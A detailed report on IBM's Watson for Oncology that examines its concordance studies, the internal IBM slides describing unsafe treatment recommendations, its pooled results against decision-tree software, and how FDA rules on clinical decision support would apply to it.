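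The New Jersey experiment by McNamara and colleagues, with 88 breast cancer cases, is the best evidence that the program could change the choices of doctors who lacked the relevant expertise. Oncologists who mainly treated other cancers shifted their choices strongly toward its advice after seeing it together with Cota's patient data. The breast cancer specialists hardly changed theirs, choosing treatments that the program graded red 8 times out of 78 before and 9 times after.

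The non-specialists ended up agreeing with the program more than the specialists did, which suggests that they sometimes followed it where a specialist would not have. In one case, the program recommended hormone treatment for an 85-year-old woman whose cancer had spread to five lymph nodes, while all three specialists chose chemotherapy. The specialists may have been wrong, but they had enough experience to disagree. UB Songdo's doctors were not oncologists, unlike the non-specialists in New Jersey.

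The Bangkok results allow a rough estimate of how the program might have affected care at UB Songdo. If its advice was unacceptable for 24 of every 100 patients there, as it was for the pairs in Bangkok, and the generalists alone would have chosen an unacceptable treatment for 40, following the program would have reduced that number by 16. But patients who could travel to an oncologist as good as those at Bumrungrad, who chose unacceptable treatments 15 percent of the time, would have done better to go. Nobody measured how UB Songdo's doctors performed without the program, and the program's error rate there may have been quite different. Tupasela and Di Nucci also question whether countries without expert panels would have access to the treatments the program recommended.

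In Copenhagen, specialists noticed that a patient had already received 11 rounds of the drugs the program suggested. A generalist might have noticed too, but would have found it harder to know what to give instead. A less obvious mistake, such as a drug combination too toxic for a 75-year-old, could have affected every similar patient at UB Songdo without anyone recognizing it. An oncologist in Bangkok could have reviewed some of the Mongolian cases remotely, but Chen did not mention any such review.

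## Jupiter Medical Center and IBM's internal review of 2017

Unlike Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, which also had its own oncologists, Jupiter Medical Center in Florida bought Watson for Oncology and advertised the purchase on television. By late July 2017, less than five months after the program went live there, a Jupiter doctor had told IBM executives that the hospital could not use it for most cases. The complaint appeared in slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, presented to colleagues that summer.

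### Public praise in Florida

In February 2017, IBM and Jupiter Medical Center announced that Jupiter would be the first US community hospital to adopt Watson for Oncology, according to South Florida Hospital News' *Jupiter Medical Center Implements Revolutionary Watson for Oncology*. *IBM's Supercomputer Is Bringing AI-Fueled Cancer Care to Everyday Americans* (Mukherjee, 2017) presented the deal as a benefit for ordinary patients who might not be able to reach the most prominent cancer centers. Jupiter had roughly 330 beds and was expanding its cancer care. That month it also announced a new 75,000-square-foot cancer institute, according to OncLive's *IBM's Watson Gains Commercial Acceptance in US* (2017).

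Abraham Schwarzberg, the hospital's chief of oncology, told South Florida Hospital News that using Watson was "like getting a second opinion from the world's best brain." Nancy Taft, who directed the breast program, called it "a knowledgeable second opinion" and stressed that it did not tell doctors what to do. She had also compared its answers with the treatment of her past patients, and said in WPTV's *'Watson' helping cancer patients at Jupiter Medical Center with their treatments*, "We were glad to see that we did do the right thing." IBM took agreement with doctors as a sign that the program was good, and Taft took it as a sign that her own decisions had been good, but neither had an independent standard to check against.

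Some of the praise came before the doctors had much experience with the program. In Health Data Management's *Watson for Oncology making debut in community hospital*, Schwarzberg said he expected it to change health care significantly, but that it was hard to know until the hospital had adjusted to it. He already knew it was not plug-and-play. Staff were entering past patients' visits, tests and procedures and checking the quality of the data.

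### A 73-year-old with lung cancer

STAT's reporters visited Jupiter in June 2017, and Scientific American reprinted their account. A nurse there spent about 90 minutes a week entering patients' details into Watson. For a 73-year-old patient with lung cancer, the program recommended a chemotherapy treatment that the oncologists had already chosen. "It's fine," Sujal Shah, one of the oncologists, said while discussing the case with colleagues.

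Shah later said that the attached articles had made him more confident in the treatment. But the program had not directly helped him decide, and it gave him no new information. One case is not enough to judge how useful the program was overall, though a hospital should expect this result when it uses a program trained by oncologists to advise other oncologists on a common disease.

The program was more useful when Jupiter's doctors could not agree on a treatment. Shah told Gizmodo, in an interview that IBM arranged, that it sometimes served as an extra opinion in those cases. But doctors often disagree because the evidence is limited, and the program's grade might then reflect only the opinion of the few MSK doctors who had trained it.

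Gizmodo conducted the interview within days of one of Norden's presentations and later described Shah's comments as neither a ringing endorsement nor harsh criticism. STAT found in the slides that an unnamed Jupiter doctor had told IBM executives the product was "a piece of s—" and that the hospital had "bought it for marketing and with hopes that you would achieve the vision."

The hospital therefore had two reasons for buying the program, but only one, the hope for better care, depended on the quality of the advice. Jupiter's television commercial described it as the first regional medical center in the country to adopt the program. Within a few months, about three dozen people had called to ask about it, according to *STAT*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a companion article by the same reporters. Nan Chen of Bumrungrad in Bangkok told the reporters that his hospital also wanted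 to look technically advanced, and that being the first to treat a patient with the program gave it "a bragging right."

A hospital could get this benefit even if its doctors ignored the advice, so IBM's growing list of customers was poor evidence that doctors found the program useful.

### What Norden told his colleagues

Norden, an oncologist who had joined IBM in 2016, gave the two presentations on June 26 and July 27, 2017. Managers throughout the Watson Health division saw the slides, according to STAT. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations," which customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found. Norden wrote that the "often inaccurate" advice raised serious questions about how IBM built the product's content and about the underlying technology.

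Norden reported that several employees, including developers and oncologists, had also "confided" in him that the product was "very limited." He blamed much of the trouble on the training, including the small number of invented patients and the reliance on one or two doctors for each cancer.

Outside IBM and its partners, only the reporters have seen the slides, and they saw only portions. Their reporting is the only source for the Jupiter doctor's remark, the employees' doubts and Norden's criticisms of IBM's research. STAT described just one unsafe recommendation in detail, so readers cannot tell how many others there were or how often the program made such mistakes. Norden was also arguing for changes to the product, which gave him a reason to collect its worst failures.

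Still, there are good reasons to trust the account. In replies printed by STAT and other publications, IBM and MSK objected to the impression the slides gave but did not deny that the slides were genuine. Caitlin Hool, MSK's spokeswoman, told STAT that the criticism reflected "the robust nature of the process" of developing the product. Doctors elsewhere, including in Copenhagen, also found serious faults without seeing IBM's documents.

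### Bevacizumab for a patient who was bleeding

The unsafe recommendation that STAT described was combination chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause bleeding because it blocks a signal that tumors use to grow blood vessels and that healthy vessels also need. Its label carried a "black box" warning, the most serious kind in the US, that it could cause "severe or fatal hemorrhage" and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding.

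Unlike most of the disagreements in Asia and Europe, this one involved a treatment that no good oncologist would defend. Eric Topol, director of the Scripps Translational Science Institute, told STAT that any dangerous recommendation from an algorithm was "extremely worrisome," since algorithms were supposed to make care safer.

STAT did not report how the mistake arose. Norden cited it in criticizing MSK's departures from standard guidelines, but it seems unlikely to have come from an unusual reading of the evidence. More likely, nobody had trained the program on a lung cancer patient with severe bleeding, so it gave this man the same advice as a patient without severe bleeding. IBM could have prevented the mistake with a simple rule, like many in ordinary prescribing software, that removed bevacizumab from the list whenever a user recorded severe bleeding.

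MSK said it believed that the recommendation came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received it. On August 6, 2018, Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, wrote that the recommendation came from internal testing and did not involve a real patient, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM Watson Health refutes media reports that its product is failing*. She said a recent media report had given the false impression that the program had recommended a potentially harmful treatment to a doctor in the field.

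The testing worked if it caught the mistake before any hospital received that version. But hospitals had been using Watson for Oncology since about 2015, and neither MSK nor DiSanzo said whether the versions already in use would have given the same advice, or when IBM corrected the mistake. Their explanation also covered only one of the several examples mentioned in the slides, some of which came from customers.

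STAT wrote that the documents contained no mention of harm to patients. Healthcare Dive misreported this as STAT saying that no patients had died because of the advice. The slides could not have supported that claim, because Norden was reviewing a product, not following patients' health. They contain no evidence that the program harmed anyone, but this is only weak evidence that it did not.

Both IBM and MSK also pointed out that a doctor always made the final decision. An oncologist at Jupiter would almost certainly have known about the warning on bevacizumab. Michael Hogarth, a professor of biomedical informatics at the University of California, San Diego, thought that the law placed full responsibility on the doctor, although he said he was not a legal expert. He compared the situation to relying on a textbook with a misprint (Nelson, 2018, *IBM Watson Oncology*). But a doctor can check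 a textbook against other books, whereas Watson's users could not see how it had reached its advice, and some had bought it because they lacked the knowledge to judge that advice themselves.

### Studies that could hardly fail

Norden told colleagues in his June presentation that the design of the concordance studies "makes negative findings unlikely." STAT did not report which features of the design he meant, but Manipal's loose rule for counting a match and its one-sided second review would both fit his description.

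Norden had helped write the Manipal study. In December 2016, six and a half months before his June presentation, he had called its results "compelling" on IBM's blog. He may have changed his mind as he learned more about the product. A journal published the study in February 2018 with his name still on it, and readers had no way of knowing that, inside IBM, he had criticized the design of such studies.

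He was more cautious in March 2017, when he told OncLive that it was "too early to know" whether the program would reduce errors or improve outcomes, but he said IBM thought it would help with value-based care, in which insurers pay for results rather than for the number of treatments. By June, he was telling colleagues that sophisticated customers would want "robust prospective evidence" that the program improved compliance with guidelines, costs and measures of quality. He thought the system as then designed was "unlikely to impact any of the above."

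IBM could have tested whether he was right, but Norden advised against a rigorous study for the time being, calling it "a very high-risk endeavor that could be embarrassing at best." At worst, he wrote, it could have "serious adverse business consequences," since IBM was already selling the program around the world.

In September 2017, ten weeks after that presentation, STAT published a comment by Norden, who had by then left IBM. He compared the program to a parachute, whose value is too obvious to need a randomized trial. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because one was about whether IBM should have run a trial before selling the product and the other about whether it should run one now. Norden also believed in the general idea of giving doctors better information, and may have had that in mind when he spoke of parachutes. But testing a parachute that plainly worked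 would not be risky, and he expected that a trial of this product might well fail. Customers could not have guessed that from his public remark.

Yoon Sup Choi, the South Korean researcher, saw IBM's commercial problem without seeing the slides. Hospitals were already buying the program, so a good study result would add little to sales, while a result showing only a marginal benefit would be bad news for IBM. "It's too risky, right?" he told STAT, in the investigation that Scientific American reprinted. Uhn Lee of Gachon Gil Medical Center saw no need to wait for more research, because he thought AI was coming to every field of medicine anyway. His argument gives a hospital a reason to gain experience with AI, but it does not show that this program was ready.

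IBM also had a cheaper and safer option than a large randomized trial. Nigam Shah of Stanford described it to Nelson. A hospital would first run the program on every patient in "silent mode," recording its advice without acting on it. If the advice proved safe, doctors would start using it, and the hospital would then track whether patients with a Watson recommendation did better than those without.

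Counting agreements in the silent stage would not be enough, because a program can match the doctors in most cases and still recommend something dangerous in a few. Specialists would have to review each mismatch, as the panel in Bangkok later did. They would also need many cases, because if a hospital tested 300 patients and found no dangerous recommendations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. But even a modest silent test might have caught a mistake like the one with bevacizumab without putting any patient at risk.

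### STAT's two investigations

Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz published their first investigation on September 5, 2017, based on visits and dozens of interviews with doctors, IBM executives and AI experts. They compared Watson to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside, because MSK's doctors supplied the advice that seemed to come from the computer. Scientific American reprinted the article the next day with a note that wrongly dates the original to September 5, 2016, although the article discusses MD Anderson's break with IBM in February 2017.

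They also found that no independent study had tested whether the program improved care. All but one of the studies came from a paying customer or had IBM employees among their authors. IBM replied that it had worked with researchers and presented its data at conferences and in peer-reviewed journals. Its executives conceded that the product was at an early stage but said it was improving quickly and saving doctors time.

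Selanikio called some of the criticism "frankly silly." He quoted the reporters' complaint that the public did not understand what the program could do, and asked why anyone would expect the public to understand software for oncologists. He had a point about the public, but he left out the reporters' much more serious complaint, in the same sentence, that some of the hospitals using the program did not understand it either.

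The second investigation, on July 25, 2018, revealed Norden's slides. It showed that Watson Health managers had known about customers' complaints while IBM was publicly praising the product, but it did not establish which executives had read the slides. Norden declined to comment because he no longer worked for IBM.

IBM told STAT that it had released 11 updates in the past year and had learned from customers' feedback. This was a fair point, since the slides were a year old and some of the faults may have been fixed by then. *IBM's Watson gave unsafe recommendations for treating cancer* (2018) reports that an IBM spokesman, Edward Barbani, also defended the use of invented patients on much the same grounds as MSK.

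Hool said the program offered "safe treatment options" but was "not equivalent to the cancer care delivered at MSK." Many customers had heard stronger claims. Much of the product's appeal was that it seemed to bring MSK's expertise to hospitals like Jupiter.

DiSanzo wrote that people who had read only certain media reports would have an "incomplete and inaccurate perspective" on the program, according to WRAL TechWire. John Kelly, the IBM senior vice president, then replied to the Wall Street Journal on August 11. He listed six examples, which Nelson describes, to show that patients had benefited. The strongest was from the Mayo Clinic, where enrollment in breast cancer trials rose from 3.5 to 6.3 patients a month after the hospital began using Watson for Clinical Trial Matching, a different product from Watson for Oncology.

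Only two of Kelly's six examples were about Watson for Oncology. One was that MSK's doctors had helped train it in 13 cancers, which is not a benefit to patients. The other was Manipal's 93 percent agreement, along with the hospital's newer statement that the program was changing its tumor board's recommendations in 9 to 11 percent of cases. These changes could have helped patients, but Kelly gave no evidence that they had.

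IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, told STAT in January 2019 that Watson for Oncology was "doing very well," according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM CEO*.

### Remedies inside IBM

Norden had proposed either adding many more training cases or starting from national guidelines and labeling MSK's departures from them. On the day STAT published its second investigation, Lisa Rometty, the Watson Health vice president in charge of oncology, told employees about similar changes. IBM would add local treatment advice, for example for doctors in China, and would use data from real patients for the first time. MSK's doctors would still provide the basis of the recommendations. STAT obtained a recording of the meeting, which Becker's Hospital Review summarized in *IBM addresses Watson Health woes by adding regional treatment advice, STAT finds*.

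A hospital official in Thailand told STAT that IBM was also working on a version with advice from the NCCN guidelines. If the program showed MSK's advice and the guidelines' advice separately, doctors could have seen where they differed. It was less clear what IBM would do with the real patient data. The words "for the first time" were also inaccurate if MSK was right that the developers had used real cases in 2014. They were even harder to reconcile with Kelly's statement, about two months earlier, that the program had taken in all of MSK's historical patient data.

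Lisa Rometty also said at the meeting that oncology revenue had fallen short of the company's target, as her team had forecast. IBM replied that revenue from Watson for Oncology and Watson for Genomics had doubled every year since their launch. Both statements could be true, because revenue can double from a low starting point and still miss its target.

For real patient data, IBM turned to Cota, a company founded by a doctor at Hackensack Meridian Health. Cota kept a database of how doctors had treated cancer patients, which a doctor could search for patients similar to their own. The two companies had been developing a joint product since June 2017, and Norden suggested in his slides that the work could give Watson the real-world evidence it lacked. He left IBM for Cota that August. In July 2018 he told STAT that a pilot at Hackensack Meridian "went well" and that the companies were expanding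 it, but gave no details.

The idea has merit regardless of Norden's new job, because doctors could learn from Cota's records what had happened to real patients, which they could not learn from invented cases. But doctors had chosen those patients' treatments for their own reasons, so comparisons between treatments could be confounded. MSK hired Cota in November 2017 and received shares in the company as part of the deal.

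## What the cases have in common and where they differ

At most hospitals that tested Watson for Oncology, its green recommendations included the doctors' choice for about half the patients or fewer. Agreement was much higher when researchers also counted the orange options.

| Hospital and patients | Compared with | IBM's part in the study | Green only | Green or orange | Main influence on the result |
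|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal, India: 638, breast | Tumor board | Employees among the authors | 46% | 73%, then 93% | Second review of mismatches only |
| Gil, South Korea: 69, colorectal | Tumor board | No IBM authors | 46% | 87% | Cancer stage |
| Gil, South Korea: 65, stomach | Tumor board | No IBM authors | 42% | 88% (doubtful) | Korean drugs and insurance |
| Changsha, China: 149, lung | Tumor board | No IBM authors | 42% | 66% | Timing of chemotherapy and radiation |
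| Beijing, China: 165, lung | Treatment received | No IBM authors | 3% | 73% | Chinese drugs, outdated treatments |
| Chinese database: 1,977, breast | Ten oncologists | Employees among the authors | 56% | Not reported | Clinical judgment |
| Bumrungrad, Thailand: 313 pairs of treatments, four cancers | Treatment received | Funding, and nine of 20 authors | 53% | Not tested | Local view of acceptable treatment |
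| Rigshospitalet, Denmark: 30, four cancers | Three oncologists | Managed the test, helped write it up | 27% | 73% | American and European guidelines |
| New Jersey, US: 88, breast | Breast cancer specialists | Employees among the authors | 79% | 88% | Same drugs and guidelines as MSK |

The only American hospital in the table had the best result under the strict rule, except for Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. Ruijin did slightly better, with 81 percent of colorectal patients in the green group, but its doctors had persuaded the program's maintainers to change some of the advice. MD Anderson measured the accuracy of a different system, and neither Jupiter nor UB Songdo published a comparison.

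IBM's involvement does not by itself explain the high figures. Its employees helped write the Manipal study, but they also helped write the Bangkok study, in which the panel rejected the program's advice more often than the doctors' treatments. Selective publication may matter more. Wu and colleagues warn that studies with low results for commercial systems may go unpublished, and the 26 Watson studies they found do not include the Copenhagen test.

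### The pooled results

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies that compared Watson with tumor boards in India, China and South Korea. The board's choice was among Watson's "recommended" treatments for 52.7 percent of 2,463 patients. When treatments Watson listed "for consideration" also counted as matches, the paper reported 81.5 percent agreement across eight studies and 1,807 patients. That figure is probably an error, because the paper's counts by cancer stage add up to 1,522 matches, or 84.2 percent.

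| Cancer | Patients | Stages I–III, green or orange | Stage IV, green or orange | All stages, green or orange | All stages, green only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 890 | 91% | 82% | 89% | 61% |
| Colorectal | 398 (1,054 for green only) | 91% | 75% | 85% | 55% |
| Lung | 374 | 63% | 91% | 80% | 36% |
| Stomach | 107 | 69% | 42% | 58% | 30% |
| **All, including ovarian and cervical** | **1,807 (2,463 for green only)** | **86%** | **81%** | **84%** | **53%** |

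Two Manipal studies supplied 1,000 of the 1,807 patients, and the calculation used a match rate of 93 percent for the larger one. If it had used the 73 percent from Manipal's first comparison instead, the overall figure would be about 77 percent. The stomach cancer average combines 57 matches among 65 patients at Gil with 5 among 42 at a Chinese hospital, so it is far from the rate at either hospital.

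Wu and colleagues did not calculate an average in their July 2026 review because the studies differed too much. They give a range of 23.2 to 95.8 percent, but the evidence for both ends is weak. The low figure is the doubtful one for early breast cancer at Gil, where Kim and colleagues also counted only green treatments. The high figure comes from only 24 women with ovarian cancer. The review's table also contains a lower result, 11.9 percent for the 42 Chinese stomach cancer patients.

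Some of the review's other numbers are inconsistent. For colon cancer in the same Chinese study, it lists 40 percent, but the abstract of *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice* lists 64 percent. The meta-analysis supports the abstract's figure. It counts 144 colon cancer matches, about 102 of them from Manipal. At 40 percent, the Chinese study would have contributed only 10, leaving 32 matches for the one remaining study, which had 30 patients. For early breast cancer, the review lists 75.5 percent green and 19.5 percent orange but a total of 77 percent. The total would be correct if the green figure were 57.5 percent.

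### Where agreement rose and fell

Watson's agreement with doctors tended to be high when there was one obvious treatment and low when there were several. Harold Burstein, a Boston oncologist, told Medical Xpress (2016) that the first Manipal results showed the program's limits "when there are many equally reasonable treatment options." Lung cancer followed the same pattern in the 2023 meta-analysis *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, where agreement was 94 percent for small cell lung cancer, which has few standard treatments, and 83 percent for the other types.

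Cancer stage did not affect agreement consistently. In the 2021 meta-analysis, agreement on breast cancer was lower in stage IV than in stages I to III. In the 2023 meta-analysis, it was higher in stages III and IV (84 percent) than in stages I and II (73 percent). Agreement is often highest in stage III, which the 2021 analysis grouped with the earlier stages and the 2023 analysis grouped with stage IV. Somashekhar and colleagues had found lower agreement in stages I and IV. Doctors have more choice in those stages because they may reasonably leave out chemotherapy in stage I and can combine and sequence drugs in many ways in stage IV.

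In colorectal cancer, agreement between Watson and doctors at one Chinese hospital fell from 88 percent in stage I to 47 percent in stage IV, according to *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*. At Ruijin, agreement was 83 percent in stage II, 94 percent in stage III and 88 percent in stage IV. Lung cancer reversed the usual pattern of lower agreement in later stages, perhaps because of a single hospital. The meta-analysis counted 54 mismatches in stages I to III, and Changsha's doctors alone had 34 mismatches over whether to give chemotherapy and radiation together, a choice that arises mainly before the cancer has spread to distant organs.

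In several countries, the program's recommendations matched doctors' choices less often for older patients, though the disagreements went in both directions. In Shanghai it recommended chemotherapy that doctors considered too much for people over 80, while at Gil it avoided a drug that doctors still gave to patients over 70. Age is partly a proxy for frailty and other illnesses, which a list of facts about the patient captures poorly. Zhou and colleagues describe a colon cancer patient for whom the program ruled out a standard drug combination because of a poor kidney test result. The doctors suspected a temporary problem, repeated the test a week later and gave the drugs. Another patient had both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. The recommended chemotherapy and radiation could have caused the tuberculosis to spread fatally, so the doctors treated it first.

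According to Fierce Biotech, Andrew Norden of IBM said the 49 percent agreement on stomach cancer at Gil should not discourage anyone, because it only meant the program needed adapting to each country. That explanation fits stomach cancer in Qingdao and lung cancer in Beijing, where missing drugs explained more than half of the mismatches, but it fits poorly for lung cancer in Changsha and complex breast cancer, where missing or unavailable drugs explained less than a fifth.

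The rule for what counted as a match affected the figures as much as any of these factors. Studies also differed in how they counted patients for whom the program could give no advice. The Changsha team began with 182 patients and dropped 33 for this reason. Counting them as mismatches would have lowered agreement from 66 to 54 percent. A South Korean study of 405 lung cancer patients remains hard to explain under any rule. Wu and colleagues list its agreement at 92 percent when only green treatments count as matches, while the same rule gave 35 percent in Xi'an.

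### Decision trees did as well or better

Wu and colleagues also reviewed eight studies of decision trees, which lead the user through a written guideline step by step. The last row of the table adds Watson's pooled results from 2021.

| Program | Cancer | Patients | Exact match or top grade | Including partial match or second grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OncoDoc2 (France) | Breast | 1,624 | 92% | Not reported |
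| OncoSurge (UK study) | Colorectal | 98 | 95% | Not reported |
| Oncoguide (Netherlands) | Colorectal | 111 | 89% | 95% |
| Oncoguide (Netherlands) | Prostate | 126 | 79% | 88% |
| EasyOncology (Germany) | Prostate | 1,873 | 94% | 99% |
| EasyOncology (Germany) | Melanoma | 111 | 78% | 97% |
| Unnamed program (UK) | Basal cell skin cancer | 304 | 45% | Not reported |
| Watson for Oncology | Seven cancers | 2,463 and 1,807 | 53% | 84% |

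EasyOncology is the closest comparison, because researchers graded its prostate cancer advice the same way as Watson's. The board's choice was among EasyOncology's top-graded options for 94 percent of patients, compared with about half for Watson. The skin cancer program did badly at deciding who should have a specialized operation, a choice that depends on the tumor's exact position and the patient's health.

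The comparison is somewhat unfair to Watson, because the decision trees mostly followed the same national guidelines as the boards they were compared with, while most of Watson's tests took place far from New York. Decision trees also offer little where the guidelines make no recommendation. In one test of Oncoguide on 109 colorectal patients, the guideline had no recommendation in 92 percent of the mismatches. Watson could grade treatments for some such patients.

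For routine cases, hospitals could get the same or better agreement from Oncoguide, whose reasoning doctors could follow. Oncoguide was also open access, while hospitals paid for Watson per patient. To justify its price, Watson had to give good advice on cases the guidelines did not cover, or better advice than the guidelines where the two differed. Nobody tested whether patients did better on Watson's advice in either situation.

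There is some evidence that OncoDoc2 had a practical effect, since the share of tumor board decisions that followed guidelines rose from 79 to 93 percent after its introduction. Wu and colleagues credit Watson with a modest improvement of the same kind in colorectal cancer at Gil, from 38.9 to 47.4 percent. A rise that small could easily be due to chance in this study, and Gil had treated nearly all of those patients before it had Watson.

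### What agreement can prove

Suppose a program and a tumor board agree on treatment for 80 of 100 patients at each of two hospitals, and a perfect judge could review every case. Among the 20 disagreements, the program might have recommended the better treatment in 15 at the first hospital but only 5 at the second. The first hospital should usually follow the program when it disagrees with the board, and the second should usually follow the board, but both would report 80 percent agreement. The judge might also find that the program and the board made the same mistake in some of the 80 cases where they agreed.

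*Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) distinguishes two reasons for handing a task to a machine: it may do the task better than people, or about as well for less effort. High agreement with experts can support only the second reason, since a program that is better than the experts must sometimes disagree with them. IBM used the second reason when it wrote that because Watson agreed with doctors, "experts can focus on what they do best."

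The program could save hospitals a small amount of time. In a Chinese colon cancer study that Zhou and colleagues cite, it took an average of 7.3 minutes per case to produce its report, and a tumor board discussion took 15.5. A hospital saves that time only if the board skips its discussion, and then no specialist is there to notice when the program is wrong.

Deciding who is right in a disagreement is harder in treatment than in diagnosis. Doctors can often check a diagnosis later, but each patient receives only one course of treatment, and nobody sees what the alternative would have done. Di Nucci and colleagues suggest that the best available sign of a superior program would be that experts often concede it is right after looking at its evidence.

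The masked panel in Bangkok came closest to such a test. The counts published by Suwanvecho and colleagues show that the program and the doctor chose different treatments in 147 of 313 pairs. The panel sided with the doctor in 61 of these, either because it found only the doctor's treatment acceptable or because it preferred that treatment. It sided with the program in 37 (a quarter of the disagreements), rejected both treatments in 28 and had no preference in 21.

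Agreement with experts matters more at a hospital that has none of its own, such as UB Songdo. In the seven pooled studies with full results, the specialists' choice was green for 55 percent of patients, orange for 29 percent and red for 10 percent, and the program did not cover the other 6 percent. A doctor working alone would therefore usually have seen the specialists' choice on the list, but for one patient in ten the program would have warned against it.

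Such hospitals have difficulty spotting bad advice. Di Nucci and colleagues also suggest that a poor health system might do better to spend the license fee on training its own specialists. Agreement with local doctors would also be the wrong test of Watson there, because the purpose is to change what those doctors do. A study at a leading hospital in the same country would be more useful, provided patients elsewhere can get the same care. In a Chinese study of 246 cervical cancer patients, the odds of a match were about a third lower for patients from rural areas, possibly because they had less access to radiation and newer drugs.

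### No randomized trial

A randomized trial could have measured the program's effect without settling which recommendation was right in each case, but nobody appears to have completed one. None of the nine studies in the 2021 meta-analysis was randomized, and Zhou and colleagues called for such trials. Of the 31 studies in the 2023 meta-analysis, 23 tested Watson, but the only three that followed patients forward in time tested other programs (OncoDoc, MATE and Oncoguide). Wu and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2025 and again noted the lack of randomized trials. They excluded studies that did not measure agreement or accuracy, so they could have missed a trial that reported only survival. But IBM would have had good reason to publicize a successful trial, and John Kelly cited none when he defended the product in August 2018.

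## What followed for IBM and for clinical AI

When John Kelly defended Watson Health's cancer products in August 2018, IBM had already laid off some of the division's staff, just before Memorial Day that May. A spokesperson said the cuts affected "a small percentage" of its workforce, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM acknowledges layoffs, still calls Watson Health its 'moon shot'*, while anonymous commenters online put the share at 50 to 70 percent. Two engineers who had worked at Phytel, one of the health data companies IBM had bought, estimated that at least 300 people had been given notice at Phytel, Explorys and Truven, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Laid-off IBM Watson Health workers call AI initiative a bust*. None of these companies had built Watson for Oncology, so the estimate reveals little about cuts to the cancer team.

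In June 2018 IBM also scaled back the part of Watson Health that sold hospitals tools for managing value-based contracts. Healthcare Dive reported that officials blamed weak demand and changes to the Affordable Care Act.

### The end of the product

IBM discontinued Watson for Genomics at the end of 2020 and also "shelved" Watson for Oncology, according to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021). The article gives no separate date for the shelving of Watson for Oncology. Konyang University Hospital in South Korea had bought the genomics program only in mid-2019.

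Current and former IBM managers told Lohr that the trouble began with the company's early preference for big, difficult projects. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, had suggested starting with something narrower, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he said. Such predictions would also have been much easier to check than a choice between cancer treatments, because a patient either has the reaction or does not.

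On January 21, 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of what remained of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners (Francisco Partners, 2022). The sale covered data and software such as MarketScan, Micromedex and medical imaging products, and IBM said it wanted to concentrate on cloud computing and AI. The companies did not disclose the price, but Ridley, in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, puts it at a reported $1 billion or more. Ridley also notes that IBM kept the core Watson technology. IBM had spent over $4 billion buying companies for the division, according to Lohr.

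### What IBM told Congress

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but IBM argued that Watson should not count as one. Bloomberg News' *This medical supercomputer isn't a pacemaker, IBM tells Congress* (2015) describes a two-year lobbying effort in which the company said that Watson was unlike a pacemaker and should not need lengthy clinical trials to prove it safe and effective.

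Eric Topol of Scripps agreed at the time, saying Watson did not need to be regulated like a traditional device because doctors made the final diagnosis. Three years later he criticized the program's unsafe advice on bevacizumab. Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, wanted such software to go through clinical trials like any other device.

Fierce Healthcare, citing STAT, reported that IBM spent $26.4 million on lobbying between 2013 and June 2017. IBM said only a fraction of that concerned health software. Congress gave IBM part of what it wanted in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016. The act exempts some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, but only if a clinician can review the basis for the software's recommendations.

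The law left much open to interpretation. The FDA published draft guidance in December 2017 and September 2019 and a final version only in September 2022, after IBM had withdrawn the product. Hospitals therefore bought Watson for Oncology either before the law existed or before there was final guidance on how it applied. No regulator had approved the program's advice, and none had required IBM to test it on patients.

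### Whether Watson would qualify today

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29, 2026. Software must meet all four of the law's conditions to be exempt from regulation as a device. The FDA does not appear to have ruled on Watson for Oncology, but comparing the conditions with what users saw makes it fairly clear whether the software would meet them.

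| Condition | Watson for Oncology |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyze medical images or signals from tests and monitors. | Probably met. Users entered test results and other facts. |
| It displays or analyzes medical information. | Probably met. |
| It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing the professional's judgment. | Probably met. The FDA accepts a ranked list of treatments. |
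| It lets the professional review the basis for the recommendations, instead of relying mainly on them. | Doubtful. |

The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by explaining in plain language how they produced the recommendations, what data they used and how the software performed in clinical studies. It also recommends showing users how the software applied its logic to their patient and whether any information was missing. IBM did not publish how Watson used its training cases to produce recommendations for a new patient, and at Gil in South Korea, Watson recommended chemotherapy for many women whose gene test results were missing.

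Two of the FDA's examples resemble Watson. The first is software that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. The FDA does not consider it a device, because it explains the ranking, identifies the studies that best match the patient and displays the warnings on the drugs' labels. The second, which ranks treatments for depression, is a device because it leaves out the full study reports, the best-matching studies and the warnings.

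Watson for Oncology is more like the depression software. It attached articles, but they were not always about similar patients. In IBM's testing, it recommended bevacizumab despite the warning on the drug's label.

IBM might have fixed this without changing the advice. The FDA accepts an expert panel's judgment as a basis for recommendations, provided users know about it. IBM could have told users that a few MSK doctors had graded invented patients. It could also have listed the number of cases for each cancer and marked where the advice departed from the NCCN guidelines, as Andrew Norden proposed. But these disclosures would have undercut the claim that the program offered a worldwide consultation. The FDA's guidance is also not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

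A deeper problem with the last condition is that the FDA's examples assume a user with enough time and training to assess the evidence. Jupiter's oncologists fit that description, but the doctors at UB Songdo in Mongolia, who had the most to gain from the software, did not. A rule that relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes therefore protects patients least in hospitals like UB Songdo.

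Regulating Watson for Oncology as a device would not necessarily have led to a randomized trial, because the FDA clears many devices on the basis of their similarity to ones already on the market. An exemption would not have shown that the advice was good, since a developer can describe its validation studies honestly even if they all measured only agreement with doctors.

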